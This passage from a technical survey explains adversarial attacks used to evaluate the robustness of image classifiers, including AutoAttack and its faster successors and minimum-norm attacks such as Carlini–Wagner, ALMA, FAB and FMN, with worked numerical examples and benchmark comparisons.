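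An image counts as broken if any of the four parts finds an adversarial example within ε. For an influential 2018 network on the RobustBench leaderboard, 4,475 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images survived APGD on cross-entropy, 4,428 survived targeted APGD, 4,475 survived FAB and 5,310 survived Square Attack. Only 4,404 survived all four, so the ensemble broke 24 more images than its best part. The gain was larger on a 2019 defence, where robust accuracy was 31.19% under the best single part and 29.35% under the ensemble. Square Attack is the weakest part on most CIFAR-10 models, but it still works when gradients are useless.

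FAB is a minimum-norm attack. It produces a distance for each image it breaks, but AutoAttack checks only whether that distance is within ε. In the ten-image example, FAB might find an adversarial example at 9.7/255 for the image whose minimal distance has that value. A test at 8/255 would record the image as robust and discard the distance, even though the curve should drop there.

A model with random components needs a different version of the ensemble, because its gradient and even its predicted label can vary from one pass to the next. In this version, APGD averages 20 gradients at each update and uses the untargeted losses. Square Attack accepts a change only if it improves the attack on average over 20 forward passes. Croce and Hein leave out FAB because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight variation in the model can make them fail. Habibi and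 colleagues used this version for their randomised model.

### The published defences of 2020

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent defence papers, 43 trained for ℓ∞ and six for ℓ2. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but one model. The reduction exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. The robust accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence fell from 66.9% to 26.93%, and that of an MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero.

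The one exception was a model with a published robust accuracy of 52.81%, for which AutoAttack gave 52.84%. The published figure came from a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, which could explain a difference of a few tenths of a point but not a drop of 40 points.

These results reflect weak testing as much as weak defences. Targeted APGD alone gave a lower robust accuracy than published for 45 of the 49 models, while APGD on cross-entropy did so for only 21. Targeted APGD was also the most consistent of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model, whereas each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some model. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest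 possible attack.

### Faster and stronger ensembles

AutoAttack has a fixed level of effort. Scionis and colleagues object that evaluators cannot run it for less time to get an approximate answer, or for longer to get a better one. In practice, people do reduce the effort. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* dropped FAB, on the grounds that it was no threat to the paper's models, and cut the gradient attacks from 100 steps to 40.

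Much of the later work tries to find the same successful attacks with less computation. Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack*, observed that successful attacks on a given model tend to start in similar directions, measured by how the logits change. Their attack records those directions in its first run and uses them to choose later starting points. At each restart it also abandons a growing share of the images, those with the lowest loss, and concentrates on those closer to being misclassified. It gave a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all of the nearly 50 models they tested, by 0.1 points on average, with about a tenth of the forward passes. Abandoned images count as robust, so abandoning them could only have raised the estimated robust accuracy.

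On data with many classes, the choice of nine targets can be improved. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, point out that the class with the second-highest logit need not be the nearest. Suppose class A's logit trails the true class's by 2, and the attack can close that gap by 1 per unit of distance. Class B trails by 4, but its gap closes by 4 per unit. If the logits were linear, A would be 2 units away and B only 1. MALT estimates this distance for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, dividing each logit gap by the length of its gradient, and attacks the nearest nine with APGD.

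MALT broke two ImageNet images that AutoAttack could not, by targeting the classes ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. In tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it broke every image that AutoAttack broke and some others, and it ran about five times faster than AutoAttack on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so MALT can change the order in which they are targeted there, but not which ones are targeted.

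Other papers change how the attack chooses its search direction. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) introduced ACG, which builds each search direction partly from earlier ones. ACG beat APGD on all but one of the models tested, apparently because it switches more often between wrong classes during a run. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) introduced a successor that beat both APGD and ACG on 90% of 30 robust models.

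*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) changed the loss instead, maximising the probability of the strongest wrong class minus that of the true class. Combined with targeted APGD, this attack took a quarter of AutoAttack's time and gave a lower robust accuracy on all 29 models tested, though only by 0.02 to 0.15 points.

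Xie and colleagues also ran 17 attacks one after another on ten leading CIFAR-10 models, which gives a rough idea of how much AutoAttack misses at 8/255. For nine of the models, the combined attacks lowered AutoAttack's estimate by less than 0.2 points. The tenth model's estimate fell by 0.99 points, from 68.06% to 67.07%, which moved it from third to fifth at the same budget. However, all 17 attacks follow gradients and may miss the same adversarial examples. Adversarial examples from another network caused a seven-point drop in one RobustBench model, far more than any of these corrections.

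The newest attacks mainly reduce computation further. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the BETA attack ran 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on the top RobustBench models, and that AutoAttack's extra time did not produce a better estimate. Liu and colleagues designed the SDM attack in 2026 to avoid the high-loss failures described above. It first lowers the probability of the true class, then that of the second most probable class, the third and so on, to raise the strongest wrong one. On eight defended networks, SDM alone broke on average 0.25 percentage points fewer images than AutoAttack, with 15–20% of the computation. When SDM replaced APGD inside AutoAttack, the ensemble broke 0.41 percentage points more images than the original.

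All of these attacks still work at one budget per run, and their relative strength can depend on which budget it is. Liu and colleagues tested a defended CIFAR-10 network at six ℓ∞ budgets and state that SDM was strongest at every one. Their own figures show otherwise:

| ℓ∞ budget | Misclassified under APGD | Misclassified under SDM |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 31.81% | 33.21% |
| 8/255 | 57.28% | 58.79% |
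| 12/255 | 79.79% | 80.16% |
| 16/255 | 92.93% | 92.63% |
| 20/255 | 98.27% | 97.92% |
| 24/255 | 99.60% | 99.46% |

SDM leads APGD by about one and a half points at 8/255, where attack developers usually compare methods, but APGD is slightly ahead from 16/255 on. Someone building a curve from fixed-budget runs would get the lowest estimate of robust accuracy by running both attacks at each budget and counting an image as broken if either succeeds.

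## Minimum-norm attacks that penalise size or follow the decision boundary

Finding the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is harder than searching a fixed ball. PGD can use a simple formula to move an image back inside the ball, but no such formula moves an image just across a neural network's decision boundary. The requirement that the label be wrong also has no useful gradient, because an image either meets it or doesn't. Penalty attacks replace this requirement with a number that falls as the image nears the boundary, and minimise that number together with the size of the perturbation. Boundary attacks treat the decision boundary near the current image as flat, which makes the distance to it easy to calculate.

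### Carlini–Wagner and the search for a weight

Szegedy and co-workers already used a penalty when they came across adversarial examples in deep networks. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the idea and tested which penalty works best. Their attack aims at one wrong class t and solves

minimise ‖δ‖p + c · h(x + δ),

where c is a positive weight and h is a misclassification term that reaches zero when the classifier chooses t. Of the seven versions of h they compared, they found this one the most effective:

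h(x′) = max(largest logit of any class other than t − f_t(x′), 0).

The worst version, cross-entropy, produced perturbations about three times as long as the best, and earlier papers had mostly used it. The average gradient of cross-entropy was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ near the closest adversarial example. A weight large enough to move the image at the start is therefore about half a million times too large when the image reaches the boundary.

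Carlini and Wagner keep each colour value between 0 and 1 by writing it as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searching over w, which can take any value. Clipping the values after every step would be simpler, but it interferes with optimisers that reuse information from earlier steps, such as Adam, the one they chose. In ℓ2 they penalise the squared length, so the complete objective is

minimise ‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖₂² + c · h(½(tanh(w) + 1)).

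Whether the attack succeeds depends on c. Suppose the true class's logit exceeds the target's by 2, and this gap shrinks by 5 for each unit of ℓ2 distance in the best direction, so the boundary is 0.4 away. For a move of length s that stops short of the boundary, the objective is s² + c(2 − 5s), which is smallest at s = 2.5c. With c = 0.1, the search settles at 0.25 and the attack fails. With c at 0.16 or above, it settles on the boundary. Multiplying every logit by 10 leaves the boundary in place but lowers this threshold to 0.016, so a value of c that works for one model can fail on another.

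A much larger c would do no harm in this flat example, but on a real network it makes the first steps follow whichever direction lowers h fastest, even if a shorter route to the boundary lies elsewhere. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that it always succeeded with c above 1 but became less effective. They therefore look for the smallest c that works. This choice gave a perturbation within 5% of the best available one 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

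Searching for c takes a lot of computation. Carlini and Wagner ran 20 steps of binary search with 10,000 steps of Adam each, or 200,000 gradient steps for one image and one target class. To find the distance to the nearest wrong label, an evaluator has to repeat this for every wrong class and keep the shortest perturbation. Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack in AttackBench only 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, so they had to shorten both the search and the runs within it.

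Carlini and Wagner's attack became known for defeating defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. It found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the distilled networks.

### Adjusting the weight during the run

Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, avoid the separate search by updating the weight at every step. Their attack, ALMA, minimises a distance D(x + δ, x) subject to r < 0. Here r is AutoAttack's DLR loss with the sign reversed, so it is positive while the label is right. Each step of ALMA reduces D + P, where the penalty P is

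- μr + μρr² + ρ²r³/6 if r ≥ 0,
- μr ÷ (1 − ρr) if r < 0.

The multiplier μ does the job of c. It is the slope of the penalty at the boundary, and a second parameter, ρ, controls how quickly the slope changes on either side. Before each step, ALMA moves μ towards the slope at the image's current position:

μ_new = αμ + (1 − α)P′(r).

Both parameters start at 1, and α is 0.9 in a run of 1,000 steps. If r is 0.5, the slope is 1 + 1 + 0.125 = 2.125, and μ rises to about 1.11. If the image has crossed the boundary and r is −0.5, the slope is 1 ÷ 1.5² ≈ 0.44, and μ falls to about 0.94. The penalty therefore grows until the label changes, then weakens, and the distance term pulls the image back towards the original.

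The averaging with α keeps μ from fluctuating too much, since ALMA changes it after every step. A standard augmented Lagrangian method nearly solves the whole problem for one value of μ before changing it. On one MNIST image, averaging reduced the final ℓ2 distance from 2.13 to 1.71. Every ten steps, ALMA multiplies ρ by 1.2 if it has found no adversarial example and r has not fallen by at least 5%. Its step size stays constant until it finds its first adversarial example, then shrinks to a hundredth of its initial value.

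Rony and colleagues compared the attacks by median ℓ2 distance, averaged over three networks for each data set. On CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner reached 0.40 with about 8,000 forward and 8,000 backward passes per image. ALMA reached 0.40 with 100 of each and 0.38 with 1,000 of each. On ImageNet, the medians were 0.57 for Carlini–Wagner and 0.35 for ALMA with 1,000 of each.

The ℓ1 results were more mixed. On ImageNet, ALMA found an adversarial example for every image, at a median distance of 12.1. FAB, a boundary attack, had a lower median of 8.9 but failed on 11% of the images. FAB therefore gives the lower estimate of robust accuracy at moderate budgets, but only ALMA's curve reaches zero. ALMA can also minimise measures of visual difference that aren't ℓp norms, because its rule for updating μ doesn't depend on the choice of distance.

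Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, treat the same trade-off as a game between two players. One player chooses the perturbation to minimise

λ₁‖δ‖p + λ₂ log(1 + e^m),

where m is the true logit minus the largest wrong logit. The other player sets the two weights, which are positive and add up to 1. It raises λ₂ while the label is right and lowers it once the label is wrong. The first player needs a smooth loss to get a gradient, but the second can use the actual label, because it only has to know whether the attack has succeeded. The attack updates the logarithms of the weights, which keeps the weights positive. A step of 0.1, for example, multiplies a weight by about 1.105. Both players move in every iteration, so one run of 500 iterations replaces the whole search for c.

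The simpler version of the attack, PDGD, takes ordinary gradient steps on this sum. That works for ℓ2, but the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms have kinks that slow the search down, and the gradient of ℓ0 is zero almost everywhere. PDPGD therefore takes the gradient step on the loss alone. This leads to a perturbation v, which PDPGD replaces with the u that minimises

κ‖u‖p + ½‖u − v‖₂²,

where κ is the step size times λ₁/λ₂. This operation, called a proximal step, has an exact solution in all four norms. For v = (0.5, −0.3, 0.05) and κ = 0.1, the results are:

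| Norm | New perturbation | What the step does |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.4, −0.3, 0.05) | lowers the largest entry |
| ℓ2 | (0.41, −0.25, 0.04) | shrinks all entries by the same factor |
| ℓ1 | (0.4, −0.2, 0) | moves every entry up to 0.1 closer to zero |
| ℓ0 | (0.5, 0, 0) | deletes entries smaller than √(2κ), here about 0.45 |

The ℓ0 step is abrupt because it either keeps an entry unchanged or sets it to zero. Matyasko and Chau also tried replacing the count of changed pixels or entries with smoother functions that still favour few changes. Scionis and colleagues use one of these functions when they run PDPGD under ℓ0 because it gives sparser perturbations.

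### A smooth count for ℓ0

Carlini and Wagner's own ℓ0 attack works by elimination. It repeatedly finds pixels that have little effect on the classifier's output and bars them from further change, so the set of changeable pixels shrinks. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count itself with a function that has a gradient:

minimise L(x + δ, y) + (1/n) Σ δᵢ² ÷ (δᵢ² + σ).

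Here n is the number of colour values and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 to one colour value adds 0.996 to the sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91, a change of 0.01 adds 0.09, and an unchanged value adds nothing. The sum is therefore close to the number of changed values when the changes are large, and it falls smoothly as a change shrinks towards zero.

While the image is classified correctly, L is the true logit minus the largest wrong logit, plus 1; once it is misclassified, L is zero. The added 1 doesn't affect the gradient, but it removes the need for a weight like c. Because the smooth count divided by n is always below 1, every adversarial example has a lower objective than every correctly classified image. Once the image crosses the boundary, the gradient comes only from the count, but L contributes again if the image crosses back.

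Minimising a smooth count tends to leave many tiny changes, each of which adds 1 to the true ℓ0 norm. After every step, σ-zero therefore sets all changes smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises by 0.01 times the step size after a success, and falls by the same amount after a failure. The step size starts at 1 and shrinks over the run. Because the attack also rescales each gradient to make its largest entry 1, only colour values with a gradient at least 30% as large as the largest can change in the first iteration. σ-zero returns the adversarial example with the fewest changed values.

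Cinà and colleagues used the same settings for all 18 models they tested. For the ℓ0 norm, they count changed colour values, so changing the red, green and blue values of one pixel gives a norm of 3. Carlini and Wagner count changed pixels, so the same change gives a norm of 1. Readers comparing ℓ0 curves from different papers have to check which count each paper uses.

### The distance to a flat boundary

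Boundary attacks start from a formula that is exact for a linear classifier. Write g(x) = f_y(x) − f_t(x) for the true class's lead over a wrong class t, and w for the gradient of g. For a linear classifier, a perturbation δ changes the lead to

g(x + δ) = g(x) + w · δ,

where w · δ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The image reaches the boundary when w · δ = −g(x). Hölder's inequality states that |w · δ| is never more than ‖w‖q ‖δ‖p when 1/p + 1/q = 1. Any perturbation that reaches the boundary must therefore have a size of at least |g(x)| ÷ ‖w‖q, and one perturbation has exactly this size. The distance is

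|f_y − f_t| ÷ ‖∇(f_y − f_t)‖q.

The norm ℓq is called the dual of ℓp. The dual of ℓ2 is ℓ2 itself, while ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are each other's duals. Suppose the lead is 2 and its gradient for two colour values is (3, 4):

| Norm of the perturbation | Size of the gradient in the dual norm | Distance | Shortest perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 2/5 = 0.4 | (−0.24, −0.32) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2/7 ≈ 0.29 | (−2/7, −2/7) |
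| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 2/4 = 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |

Each of these perturbations reduces the lead by exactly 2. The ℓ∞ perturbation changes both values by the full amount, because this gives the same norm as changing only one. The ℓ1 perturbation changes only the second value, which has the most effect on the lead.

With more than two classes, the nearest boundary is with the wrong class that has the smallest ratio of the correct class's score lead over it to the size of that lead's gradient. MALT ranks its target classes by the same ratio.

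### DeepFool

Near any one image, a linear approximation describes a neural network fairly well, so *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applies the formula repeatedly. At the current image, the attack computes the lead and its gradient for every wrong class, picks the class with the smallest estimated distance, and moves straight to the estimated boundary. In ℓ2, this step is −g(x)w ÷ ‖w‖₂². The attack repeats this process from each new image until the label is wrong. Because the steps often end almost exactly on the boundary, DeepFool lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

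DeepFool quickly finds a point on the boundary, but not necessarily the nearest one. Suppose u and v are the changes to two colour values, and the true class's lead is 1 − u − v². At the original image, the lead is 1 and its gradient is (−1, 0), so DeepFool moves to the boundary point u = 1, v = 0. With the extra 2%, it returns a distance of 1.02. The nearest boundary points are at u = 0.5 and v = ±0.71, a distance of 0.87. DeepFool misses them because the gradient at the original image is zero in the v direction, so the attack doesn't change v.

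Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but in 2015 it improved on the penalty method of Szegedy and co-workers. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 3.0% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 3.9% for the penalty method, which took more than 30 times as long.

DeepFool looks for a change in the predicted label, whether or not the original prediction was right. So for a robustness curve, the evaluator has to set the distance to zero for images the classifier already mislabels.

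### FAB step by step

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces FAB, which starts from the same linear approximation but adds a pull towards the original image. FAB also handles the pixel range differently. DeepFool ignores the range when it projects onto the flat boundary, and clips the colour values afterwards. In the example with gradient (3, 4), suppose the second value is 0.1, so it can fall by only 0.1. Clipping turns the ℓ2 step (−0.24, −0.32) into (−0.24, −0.1), which reduces the lead by 1.12 instead of 2 and leaves the image short of the boundary. FAB finds the nearest point that is both on the flat boundary and within the pixel range. The step to that point is (−0.53, −0.1), with length 0.54. If no image within the pixel range reaches the flat boundary, FAB moves as close to it as the range allows.

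The curved example above shows the rest of the method. A first FAB run starts at the original image and misses the nearest points just as DeepFool does, because the gradient has no v-component while v is zero. FAB can restart from a random point, at half the distance of the best adversarial example so far. Suppose a restart begins at u = 0, v = 0.5, where the lead is 0.75 and its gradient is (−1, −1). Ignoring the pixel range, one iteration goes as follows:

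1. **Projection.** FAB approximates the boundary by the line u + v = 1.25. It projects the current image onto this line at (0.375, 0.875), a distance of 0.53, and the original image at (0.625, 0.625), a distance of 0.88.
2. **Extrapolation.** It makes both moves 5% longer, so that the image is more likely to cross the real boundary.
3. **Bias towards the original.** It takes a weighted average of the two end points. The weight α on the original's end point is 0.53 ÷ (0.53 + 0.88) ≈ 0.38, but FAB caps it at 0.1. The new image is at (0.42, 0.87).
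4. **Backward step.** The lead there is about −0.18, so the label is wrong. FAB records the distance, 0.97, and then moves the image back towards the original by multiplying its perturbation by β = 0.9. This gives (0.378, 0.783), which is just inside the boundary.

The next iteration crosses the boundary again at a distance of 0.875, about 1% more than the minimum. The backward step keeps the search going after a success, whereas DeepFool would have stopped. The bias moves the image along the boundary towards the original, but it is very weak when the image is close to the boundary, where α is small. The linear approximation is reliable near the current image but not near the original, so FAB relies mainly on the current image's projection.

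After the last iteration, FAB searches the straight line between its best adversarial example and the original image. If the wrong class leads by 0.3 at the adversarial example and trails by 1.7 at the original, a linear estimate puts the boundary 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 1.7) = 15% of the way back to the original. FAB tests that point and replaces one end of the line with it. It does this three times in total. The published formula for the estimate has a sign error in its denominator, which adds the two signed leads (0.3 and −1.7) when it should subtract the second from the first.

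Croce and Hein tested these additions on an MNIST network trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The bias alone gave a lower robustness curve than DeepFool's. FAB with the backward step did better when it also used the bias, and 100 restarts lowered the curve further.

### Rescaled logits and many classes

Like the DLR loss, FAB is unaffected by multiplying all the logits by a positive number or adding a constant to them. Croce and Hein prove that it returns the same adversarial example in both cases. Multiplying the logits by 100 in the earlier example raises the lead to 200 and the ℓ2 size of its gradient to 500, so the distance is still 0.4. The projections and α depend only on such ratios, and the backward step doesn't use the logits.

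They tested this on a CIFAR-10 defence with very large logits. At 8/255, PGD on cross-entropy left a robust accuracy of 90.2%. When they divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced it to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it to 2.5%. FAB reached 0.3% on the original model without adjustment. FAB therefore avoids one cause of useless gradients, but it still needs gradients that point towards the boundary.

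The standard form of FAB needs every class's gradient at every iteration. Rony and colleagues counted ten backward passes per iteration on CIFAR-10, and ImageNet would take 1,000. The targeted form fixes one wrong class in advance and needs only one gradient per iteration, that of the wrong class's logit minus the true class's logit. Cinà and colleagues found that some implementations lose part of this saving by computing the gradients of the two logits separately.

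The target only guides the search, and any wrong label counts as a success. Croce and Hein report that the targeted form almost always gave lower robust accuracy than the standard form on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but the standard form was usually better on MNIST.

### FAB against PGD in 2020

Croce and Hein compared FAB with PGD at five budgets per model. They used six models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and three for Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes. PGD had 1.5 times as many iterations, to make up for FAB's extra forward pass in each one. The table gives the average robust accuracy over all models and budgets, so the lower figure belongs to the stronger attack:

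| Data | Norm | PGD | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and CIFAR-10, 100 restarts | ℓ∞ | 46.07% | 45.47% |
| | ℓ2 | 44.94% | 35.57% |
| | ℓ1 | 49.51% | 29.46% |
| Restricted ImageNet, 10 restarts (5 in ℓ1) | ℓ∞ | 26.91% | 27.83% |
| | ℓ2 | 31.75% | 33.24% |
| | ℓ1 | 40.64% | 38.12% |

FAB performed best in all three norms on the smaller images, and a single run covered all five budgets in less total time. On Restricted ImageNet, PGD was slightly better in ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

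The averages hide large differences between models. In ℓ2, PGD was up to 64.8 points behind the best attack, while FAB was never more than 1.6 points behind. PGD did especially badly on the MNIST network trained for ℓ∞, whose gradients were of little use to it in ℓ1 and ℓ2. When Croce and Hein excluded that network from the ℓ1 and ℓ2 results, FAB was still ahead on most measures. In ℓ∞, however, FAB was up to 17.1 points behind the best attack, compared with 10.7 for PGD.

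These results are weak evidence of how FAB compares with current fixed-budget attacks, because the PGD in this comparison maximised cross-entropy with a fixed step size. APGD with the DLR loss is considerably stronger.

### Starting from an adversarial image

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) present a method usually called the Brendel–Bethge attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. It starts on the other side of the decision boundary, from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original. In their experiments, this was the closest such image in the data set. The attack uses up to ten steps of binary search on the line between the two images to find a point near the boundary, then moves along the boundary towards the original.

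At each step, the attack uses the gradient to make a linear approximation of the decision boundary. It then finds the image closest to the original, in the chosen norm, that lies on this approximate boundary, stays within the pixel range and is no more than a set distance from the current image. The distance limit keeps the attack where the approximation is reliable. The method works in ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Because it stays close to the boundary, it can work even when gradients near the original image are useless. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, it found a median ℓ2 distance of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini–Wagner. On a similarly trained CIFAR-10 network, the difference was small (0.72 compared with 0.75).

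The attack needs an adversarial starting point. Brendel and colleagues suggest an image of another class, random noise or the result of another attack, but the classifier may well give the noise the original label, and the other attack may fail. Cinà and colleagues found that the original code crashes if even one image lacks a valid starting point. Rony and colleagues left the attack out of their comparison because its official implementations kept crashing.

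Scionis and colleagues include ALMA, PDPGD, PDGD and σ-zero in the pool for their 2026 ensembles, but not Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool, FAB or Brendel–Bethge.

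## Minimum-norm attacks that adjust the perturbation budget as they run

Some attacks adjust PGD's radius ε as they search, because an image's distance to its closest adversarial example isn't known in advance. At each iteration, they take one PGD step and project the result using the current ε. If the classifier mislabels the new image, the attack records the size of the perturbation and shrinks the radius. Otherwise, it widens the radius. At the end, it returns the smallest perturbation that worked. These attacks need no penalty weight, and each iteration takes only one forward and one backward pass.

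### Decoupled Direction and Norm

Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, built such an attack for the ℓ2 norm and called it DDN. At each iteration, DDN computes the gradient g of the cross-entropy loss at the current image and makes three updates:

- δ ← δ + α · g ÷ ‖g‖₂
- ε ← (1 − γ)ε if the current image has a wrong label, and (1 + γ)ε if it doesn't
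- δ ← ε · δ ÷ ‖δ‖₂

DDN then clips the image to the pixel range and can round it to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. The gradient affects only the perturbation's direction, and the predicted label affects only its length. In the experiments, ε starts at 1, γ is 0.05, and the step size α falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run.

The value of γ follows from the rounding. The smallest possible change to an image file alters one colour value by 1/255. To reach it, ε must fall below 1.5/255, or about 0.006, because larger changes round to something bigger. A hundred successes in a row shrink ε from 1 to 0.95¹⁰⁰, which is also about 0.006. Once the best direction has settled, successes and failures tend to alternate. Each pair multiplies ε by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so ε falls by 0.25% every two iterations.

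DDN avoids the search for a weight that makes the Carlini–Wagner attack slow. When Rony and colleagues ran that attack on MNIST, the best weight varied between images from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. They then compared the two attacks on 1,000 images from each data set, using networks with no special defence:

| Data | Carlini–Wagner: median ℓ2 distance | Carlini–Wagner: gradients computed | DDN, 100 iterations | DDN, 1,000 iterations |
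|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.41 | 54,007 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.145 | 36,009 | 0.133 | 0.132 |
| ImageNet | 0.398 | 21,309 | 0.323 | 0.319 |

DDN was slightly worse on MNIST and better on the other two data sets, even though it had to return images with rounded colour values. Running ten times as many iterations made little difference.

DeepFool's median on ImageNet, 0.266, was lower than that of either attack, but it failed on 1.5% of the images, while DDN with 1,000 iterations succeeded on all of them. The two robustness curves therefore cross, with DeepFool giving the better estimate around the middle and DDN at large budgets.

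Rony and colleagues plotted robustness curves for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, keeping the smallest perturbation that Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool or DDN found for each image. Their network, trained on DDN's adversarial examples, had a robust accuracy of 67.6% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and 39.9% at 1.0, compared with 56.1% and 24.4% for an influential network from 2018. The comparison favours their network because the older one was trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. On the older network at 0.5, DDN alone gave 56.9% and Carlini–Wagner alone gave 57.1%, both higher than the combined 56.1%, so each missed some images that another attack broke.

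DDN can also help choose budgets for fixed-budget attacks. *AEGIS* (2025), a study of hiding the identity of 3D face avatars, used DDN to estimate the smallest effective ℓ2 perturbation, which averaged about 5.7 over ten people. It then ran fixed-budget attacks at 6 and 12. The DDN perturbations transferred poorly to a separate face-recognition system, which still verified 90% of the avatars. This fits Biggio and Roli's objection that examples just past a decision boundary are fragile, although the experiment is small.

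### Why DDN works only in ℓ2

DDN always rescales the perturbation to length ε, even if it is already shorter. Pintor and colleagues argue that this hinders the search in other norms, especially those that favour sparse changes. In ℓ0, rescaling does not change the perturbation's size, because halving every change leaves the number of changed values the same.

In ℓ∞, rescaling a perturbation to fit the radius shrinks even the changes that are already within it. Suppose a perturbation changes two colour values by 8 and 2, and the radius is 4. Rescaling gives 4 and 1. Projection into the ball gives 4 and 2, because the second change is already within the limit and reducing it wouldn't lower the norm.

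### The Fast Minimum-Norm attack step by step

Pintor and colleagues designed the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN) to apply DDN's approach under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. FMN uses the logit difference L as its loss to avoid the vanishing gradients of cross-entropy, with L defined to be positive while the classifier's prediction is correct.

FMN normally starts from the original image, with a radius of zero and no recorded success. It then repeats these steps:

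1. Compute L and its gradient g at the current image.
2. If the label is right and FMN hasn't yet found an adversarial example, set ε = ‖δ‖p + L ÷ ‖g‖q. This is the current size of the perturbation plus the linear estimate of the remaining distance to the boundary.
3. If the label is right but FMN has already found an adversarial example, multiply ε by 1 + γ.
4. If the label is wrong, record the perturbation if it is the smallest so far. Then set ε to (1 − γ)ε or to the smallest recorded size, whichever is less.
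5. Take a step of ℓ2 length α in the direction that lowers L: δ ← δ − α · g ÷ ‖g‖₂.
6. Project δ into the ball of radius ε and clip the image to the pixel range.

With the linear estimate in step 2, the user doesn't need to choose an initial radius, as DDN requires. After the first success, the radius is probably close to the right value, so FMN makes only small corrections.

The correction rate γ shrinks during the run. At iteration k of K, it is

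γₖ = γ_K + ½(γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

where γ₀ is the initial rate and γ_K the final one. In a run of 1,000 iterations from 0.05 to 0.0001, the rate is about 2.5% halfway through and 0.13% after 900 iterations. DDN's constant 5% would keep the radius jumping back and forth across the boundary. FMN's step size α follows the same cosine schedule.

Each norm has its own projection. The table applies them to the perturbation (0.6, −0.3, 0.1), with a radius of 0.4 in ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1, and a limit of one changed value in ℓ0:

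| Norm | Result | What the projection does |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.4, −0.3, 0.1) | cuts every entry larger than 0.4 back to 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | (0.35, −0.18, 0.06) | shrinks all entries by the same factor |
| ℓ1 | (0.35, −0.05, 0) | moves every entry 0.25 closer to zero, stopping at zero |
| ℓ0 | (0.6, 0, 0) | keeps the entry with the largest absolute value |

A perturbation that is already inside the ball stays as it is.

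### An illustration of the radius updates

The following ℓ2 run uses invented numbers. The correction rate stays at 5%, close to what FMN would use in the first few of 1,000 iterations.

| Check | Size of the perturbation | L | Smallest success so far | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | none | 0 + 2.0/5 = 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.3 | none | 0.400 + 0.3/3 = 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.500 | −0.2 | 0.500 | 0.500 × 0.95 = 0.475 |
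| 4 | 0.475 | −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.475 × 0.95 = 0.451 |
| 5 | 0.451 | 0.05 | 0.475 | 0.451 × 1.05 = 0.474 |
| 6 | 0.474 | −0.1 | 0.474 | 0.474 × 0.95 = 0.450 |
| 7 | 0.450 | −0.02 | 0.450 | 0.450 × 0.95 = 0.428 |

The gradient has size 5 at the first check and 3 at the second. The first estimate is too small because the boundary isn't flat, but the second is large enough. A perturbation of 0.451 fails at the fifth check, yet a slightly smaller one succeeds at the seventh because the gradient steps in between improved the perturbation's direction. Shrinking the radius alone would only have found the boundary along the original direction.

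The limit in step 4 matters after a run of failures. Suppose the smallest successful perturbation has norm 0.450 and several failures have widened the radius to 0.500. A success there would normally reduce the radius to 0.475, but another success at that radius would be no improvement, so FMN sets the radius to 0.450 instead.

### How FMN compared with earlier attacks

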